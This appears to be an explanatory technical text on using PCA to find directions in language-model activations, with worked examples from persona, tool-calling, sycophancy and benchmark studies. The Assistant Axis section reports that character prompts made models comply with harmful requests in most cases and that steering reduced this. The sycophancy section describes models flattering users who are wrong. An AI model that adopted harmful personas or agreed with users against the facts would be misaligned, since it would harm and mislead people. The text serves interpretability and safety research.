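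A search for directions with different functions has to compare their effects. For small pushes, one can require v₁ and v₂ to be perpendicular and the changes they cause in a later layer, Jv₁ and Jv₂, to be perpendicular too. The right singular vectors of J satisfy both conditions. For the layer that depends only on h₁ + h₂, they are (1, 1)/√2, with a gain of √2, and (1, −1)/√2, with a gain of zero. The SVD therefore correctly finds one function, while counting the neuron axes would give two.

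## PCA on averaged activations: personas, tools and benchmark tests

Variance is often a poor way to rank directions, but researchers can make it more useful by changing the data. Raw activations vary with the current word, its position and the topic of the text, and any of these can cause more variance than the concept being studied. Many recent studies therefore run PCA on activations averaged over many texts, or on differences between the activations of paired texts, so that the concept accounts for more of the remaining variance.

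### What averaging and subtracting do

Suppose each text belongs to a group, such as all the answers a model gives while playing one character. If the texts in a group vary independently, the variance of the group averages along any direction is roughly

(variance between groups) + (variance within groups) / n

where n is the number of texts per group. For example, let the groups differ along one direction with variance 1, while the topics of individual texts vary along a perpendicular direction with variance 30. PCA on the individual texts puts the topic direction first. With averages of 100 texts, the topic variance drops to 0.3, and the direction that separates the groups comes first.

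Using the same questions in every group also helps. If a question shifts the activations by the same amount in every group, it shifts all the averages equally, and centring removes the shift.

The first direction can only describe a difference between groups that someone chose to include. Its rank also depends on how many groups fall on each side, so the same contrast could rank first for one list of prompts and far down for another, with no change in the model. If a fraction p of the averages falls into one cluster and the rest into another, with their centres a distance D apart, the gap contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance. For 275 groups split evenly, that is 0.25D². If only ten are in the smaller cluster, it is 0.035D², about a seventh as much.

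Another option is to pair texts that differ mainly in the concept and subtract their activations, which removes whatever the two texts share. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran PCA on the differences between gendered word pairs, such as "she" and "he", to find a gender direction in word embeddings. Zou and colleagues also used PCA on differences in their 2023 work on representation engineering, a set of methods for reading and steering language models through directions in their activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes Zou and colleagues' method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), as PCA on the differences between pairs of activations.

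Centring the differences between pairs can remove the concept that PCA is meant to find. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), where the first coordinate is the concept and the second is noise. SVD without centring returns (1, 0), the concept. PCA first subtracts the mean difference, (2, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so it returns the noise. Reversing the order of subtraction in a random half of the pairs avoids this, because the mean difference is then close to zero.

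### The Assistant Axis

Language models can play many characters but normally answer as a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used PCA to find where this default persona lies relative to the others.

Lu and colleagues wrote 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from "editor" to "ghost" and "hive". Each role had five system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation), and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged whether each answer was fully in character, or showed some of the character's traits while still identifying itself as coming from an AI. They averaged the residual stream over all the response tokens, separately for these two kinds of answer, so one role could produce two vectors. They then centred the role vectors and ran PCA, usually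 at the middle layer.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Directions needed for 70% of their variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |

The persona directions together accounted for only 19–34% of the variance in the models' answers to ordinary chat messages. Most of the rest probably comes from the content and syntax of the answers.

In all three models, the first direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts towards one end, and roles such as reviewer and consultant towards the other. Lu and colleagues then projected the default Assistant's average activation onto this direction. The Assistant was only 3% of the range of role scores away from the reviewer end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% of the range away from either end.

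The design of the data may have helped this direction come first. Many roles contributed two vectors, one from answers where the model called itself an AI and one from answers where it didn't, so the data already contained a contrast between AI and non-AI identities. Running PCA on only the fully in-character vectors would show how much this matters. The roles also included many professions and many fantastical beings, and a list of 275 professions would be very unlikely to produce the same axis.

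Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 character traits, using the difference between answers that showed a trait and answers that avoided it. The first direction ran from traits like "conscientious" and "calm" to traits like "flippant" and "bitter", which again resembles a contrast between the Assistant and everything unlike it. The similar result is somewhat reassuring, but Claude Sonnet 4 also helped write this list, so the two lists aren't fully independent.

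### Comparing the axis between models and layers

The three models don't share coordinates, so Lu and colleagues compared the roles' positions along each model's first direction instead of comparing the directions. They computed the cosine between every role vector and the first direction in each model, then correlated these cosines between models. SVCCA uses the same idea, with images in place of roles.

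On the first direction, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the second, Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with either was below 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.56, and Gemma's direction was nearly unrelated to theirs.

The axis also seems to exist before the training that turns a model into an assistant. When the base version of Gemma processed answers written by the trained version, its first direction had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the trained model's. Both models read the same text, so the result shows that the base model represents the differences between these answers in much the same way, but it doesn't show that the base model would produce the same personas itself.

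For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues replaced the first principal direction with what they call the Assistant Axis, the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the fully in-character role vectors. The cosine between the two directions was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. That is much higher than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, but a cosine of 0.71 still means an angle of 45 degrees, with half of the Assistant Axis's squared length outside the principal direction. They compared the two directions only within each layer, so the results don't show whether the axis keeps its direction from one layer to the next.

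In a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first principal direction did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, and the default Assistant wasn't at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the contrast, whose meaning doesn't depend on what varies most.

### Steering along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added multiples of it to a middle layer at every token. They gave the models roles close to the Assistant, such as "lawyer" or "debugger", and asked questions like "Who are you?" Unsteered models usually described themselves as AI. Steering away from the Assistant end made them adopt the role's identity more often. Qwen tended to describe an invented human life with a birthplace and years of experience, Gemma tended to portray nonhuman characters, and Llama did both equally often. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama switched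 to mystical, poetic prose.

The axis may partly measure writing style, as that prose suggests, because the role vectors average over the words of the answers and a bard writes differently from a consultant. Asking every character to answer in the same plain format would help separate style from persona.

The safety results are hard to explain by style alone. Lu and colleagues used prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. These prompts got harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same requests without a character. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, often because the model engaged with the question but gave harmless advice. Steering along the first principal direction had similar effects.

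The two directions differed more in a gentler intervention, which changes the activations only when the model strays too far. With v as the unit vector along the axis and τ as a threshold, it replaces h with

h − v × min(v·h − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the score v·h is 3, this adds 2v, which raises the score to 5. If the score is already above 5, nothing changes. Capping eight layers of Qwen or 16 layers of Llama in this way cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four tests of ability. Capping along the first principal direction was less effective, so the labelled contrast was the better choice even in models where PCA had found a similar axis.

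The score measures distance from the Assistant, not harmfulness. Models that scored lower in one turn, meaning they were farther from the Assistant, tended to give more harmful answers in the next (correlation 0.39–0.52). But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, and only "demon" led to a high rate of harmful answers.

### Fifteen tools in fourteen dimensions

Averages can also make the number of important directions look small. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how models choose between tools. Tools are outside functions, such as a weather service, that a model calls by writing their names. For each of 15 tools, they averaged the residual stream at the last token of the prompt over two or three example requests. They then centred the tool vectors and took their SVD. In the five models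 with full results, the first 10 or 11 directions explained 90% of the variance.

The most PCA could have found is 14. Centred vectors add up to zero, so

c₁₅ = −(c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₄)

and the last vector lies in the space spanned by the others. In general, K centred averages span at most K − 1 dimensions, whatever the width of the model. Three averages always lie in a plane, for example, so two directions explain all of their variance.

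The first baseline is a set of independent random vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such vectors are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so their variance is spread almost evenly over the 14 available directions. Capturing 90% of the variance should then take 13 directions (0.9 × 14 = 12.6, rounded up), and Zekun Wu and colleagues found an average of 13.0. The tool vectors are somewhat compressed compared with this baseline.

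However, unlike the random points, the requests all shared a long prompt listing the available tools. A better control keeps the prompt and replaces the tool requests with questions about unrelated topics, such as Roman history or quantum physics. The table shows how many directions were needed to explain 90% of the variance.

| Model | 15 tools | 15 other topics | 200 tools | 200 other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
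| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 9 | 36 | 39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 10 | 8 | 80 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 9 | 72 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 7 | 84 | 11 |

With 15 averages, the other topics needed even fewer directions than the tools did, but with 200 the result depended on the model. The compression therefore isn't specific to tools. The last figure for Gemma 3 12B is low because one direction explained 72% of the variance between topics.

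The same control shows that nearly all of the similarity between the tool vectors before centring came from the shared prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, their average cosine was 0.960, while the averages for other topics had a cosine of 0.957 with one another.

Prompt length and the choice of tools also changed the number of directions. In Gemma 3 4B, PCA needed 57 directions for 500 real tools but only 22 for 1,000, because the descriptions made the prompt so long that the activations contracted. Selecting the 500 tools by another rule gave 30 directions. Zekun Wu and colleagues treat the PCA results only as an illustration.

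The main evidence comes from subtracting one tool vector from another and adding 0.7 times the difference to a new request's activation at the last layer. In eight models, this switched the call to the target tool for 56–78% of 210 ordered pairs of tools. Random vectors of the same length changed the call for at most three pairs in the models where they were tried.

They also compared this difference with a LAT direction, the top singular vector of the uncentred differences between the two tools' individual examples. In Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers of pairs the two methods switched differed by at most four. In the last layer of Gemma 3 4B, LAT switched 101 pairs and the difference between averages switched 119. When the examples have labels, PCA seems to add little to a difference between averages.

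### Mixed components in a study of sycophancy

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed more than one direction because earlier work had found several separate forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

The 200 pairs of prompts come from multiple-choice questions in which the user favours an option the model wouldn't choose by itself. Both prompts in a pair end with "Answer: (A)", but option A is the user's choice in the sycophantic version and the model's own in the honest version. Since the final tokens are the same, the difference in activations can't come from them.

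Chen and colleagues centred the 200 differences and kept the first 100 principal directions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 150 for Gemma-2-9B. The K − 1 limit applies here too, so the centred differences span at most 199 dimensions. The 150 directions kept for Gemma are about three quarters of that maximum. They also tried keeping 200 directions, one more than the data can determine.

To steer, they subtract the mean difference μ from an activation h and split the result into a part p inside the subspace and a remainder r. A single number β then sets the strength:

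h_new = μ + β²p + βr

Setting β above 1 made the models more honest, and setting it below 1 made them more sycophantic. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between β and honesty was 0.92, compared with 0.46 for the best baseline. Scaling only p gave a correlation of −0.21 and scaling only r gave 0.18, so scaling either part alone doesn't work well.

Chen and colleagues describe the method as rescaling activations rather than pushing them towards honesty or sycophancy. But substituting r = h − μ − p gives

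h_new = βh − (β − 1)μ + β(β − 1)p

Because μ points from honest to sycophantic activations, the middle term acts as ordinary steering towards honesty whenever β is above 1. This steering probably isn't the whole explanation, because the mean-difference steering baseline had a correlation of only −0.12. Repeating the experiment with μ set to zero would show how much it contributes.

Chen and colleagues applied the unembedding to both signs of the first ten principal directions. One sign tended to give words about reasoning and fact, while the other gave words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "sure", mixed with rare programming terms like "MockMvc" that have no obvious connection to sycophancy. They conclude that the subspace contains noise as well as signal, and that the remainder r helps to compensate for the noise.

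Centring may also have contributed, because it removes the average difference between sycophantic and honest answers. The principal directions then describe how pairs deviate from that average. Some deviations may correspond to different forms of sycophancy, but others could easily come from the questions.

### Patterns that PCA creates

PCA can also produce orderly shapes from data with no underlying structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein described in 2018 how, when a point takes random steps in a space with many dimensions, its scores on the principal directions form smooth waves over time. The scores on the first direction form half a cosine wave, those on the second a full wave, and so on.

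This happens because a random walk is a running sum. Slow waves change little at each step, so they need a large amplitude to account for steps of the usual size. Wave number k changes about k times as fast as the first, so its amplitude is proportional to 1/k and its variance to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, direction k explains a share of

6 / (π²k²)

of the variance in a long walk. The first three directions explain 61%, 15% and 7%, so the walk looks low-dimensional even though its steps go in all directions. And because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second score against the first gives a neat parabola.

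Because the residual stream is a running sum, plotting one token's activations at successive layers on their first two principal directions could produce a smooth arc even if each layer had added a random vector. The same can happen with training checkpoints or turns in a conversation. Lu and colleagues tracked how models drifted away from the Assistant persona over a conversation, but they projected each turn onto an axis fixed beforehand, so this problem doesn't affect their result.

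A good control for such a path is to shuffle its steps and add them up again. This keeps the size and direction of every step, so an arc that remains after shuffling is not evidence about their order. For averages, the equivalent is to shuffle the texts between groups before averaging. This removes real differences between groups, so any variance the first direction still explains is noise. Fitting PCA separately on two halves of the prompts shows whether a direction depends on particular examples. None of these controls would have detected the effect of the shared prompt in the tool study. Detecting it required a second set of requests under the same prompt.

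### PCA on two benchmarks

*AxBench* compares methods for finding directions for 500 concepts, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the detection test, each method scores new texts for whether they contain a concept. In the steering test, each method is used to add a concept to the model's answers. Another model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The table gives averages over the four layers.

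| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA did better than chance at detection but trailed nearly every other method in the table on both tests. It narrowly beat the linear probe at steering, although the probe was one of the best detectors.

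PCA did poorly in *AxBench* largely because of how it was applied. For each concept, *AxBench* ran PCA only on texts that contained the concept, and centring subtracted what those texts had in common. The first direction therefore captured whatever varied most from token to token. Adding texts without the concept made no significant difference, presumably because the ordinary variation between tokens was still much larger than the variation due to the concept.

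LAT had a similar problem. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues formed its pairs at random, without using the labels. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, the difference between two independently drawn activations has covariance 2C, which has the same principal directions as C. This version of LAT therefore differs from PCA on the raw activations only in scaling every difference to unit length. In the tool study, by contrast, each difference was between examples of two known tools, and LAT nearly matched subtraction.

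Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* had been unfair to sparse autoencoders. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts instead of relying on a language model's descriptions. With these labels, steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but remained below prompting. However, they first discarded features that scored poorly on a proxy for steering ability, then kept only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, whereas *AxBench* fixes the concepts in advance. Their result therefore shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but not that it has a good one for any given concept.

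*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests more narrowly whether a method can find the features of an activation that hold a particular variable in a task such as answering multiple-choice questions, doing arithmetic or identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The method re-expresses the activation as a set of features and selects the relevant ones. The benchmark then replaces those features' values with their values on an altered prompt and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

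Distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from examples of the desired effect, did best. Features from PCA and sparse autoencoders generally did no better than individual neurons. Sparse autoencoders did worst overall, although PCA did very poorly on multiple-choice questions.

The two benchmarks probably rank PCA differently because they use it differently. *AxBench* uses only the direction with the most variance. In *MIB*, PCA supplies candidate directions, and a later step can select low-variance ones that matter to the task. A full set of principal directions also preserves the whole activation, while a sparse autoencoder always loses some of it. The narrow tasks in *MIB* may also help, because prompts built from the same template vary less in irrelevant ways.

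PCA may have failed on multiple-choice questions because there were too few examples to supply a full set of directions. That task has only 110 training prompts, according to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. With one activation per prompt, PCA can find at most 109 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arad and colleagues ran an open competition on the same benchmark, and one team made substantial gains with trained projections, some of them nonlinear.

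In *AxBench*, using labels to choose a sparse autoencoder's feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve its steering. Using the same labels to choose among the first hundred principal directions would show how much of PCA's low score comes from always taking the first one.
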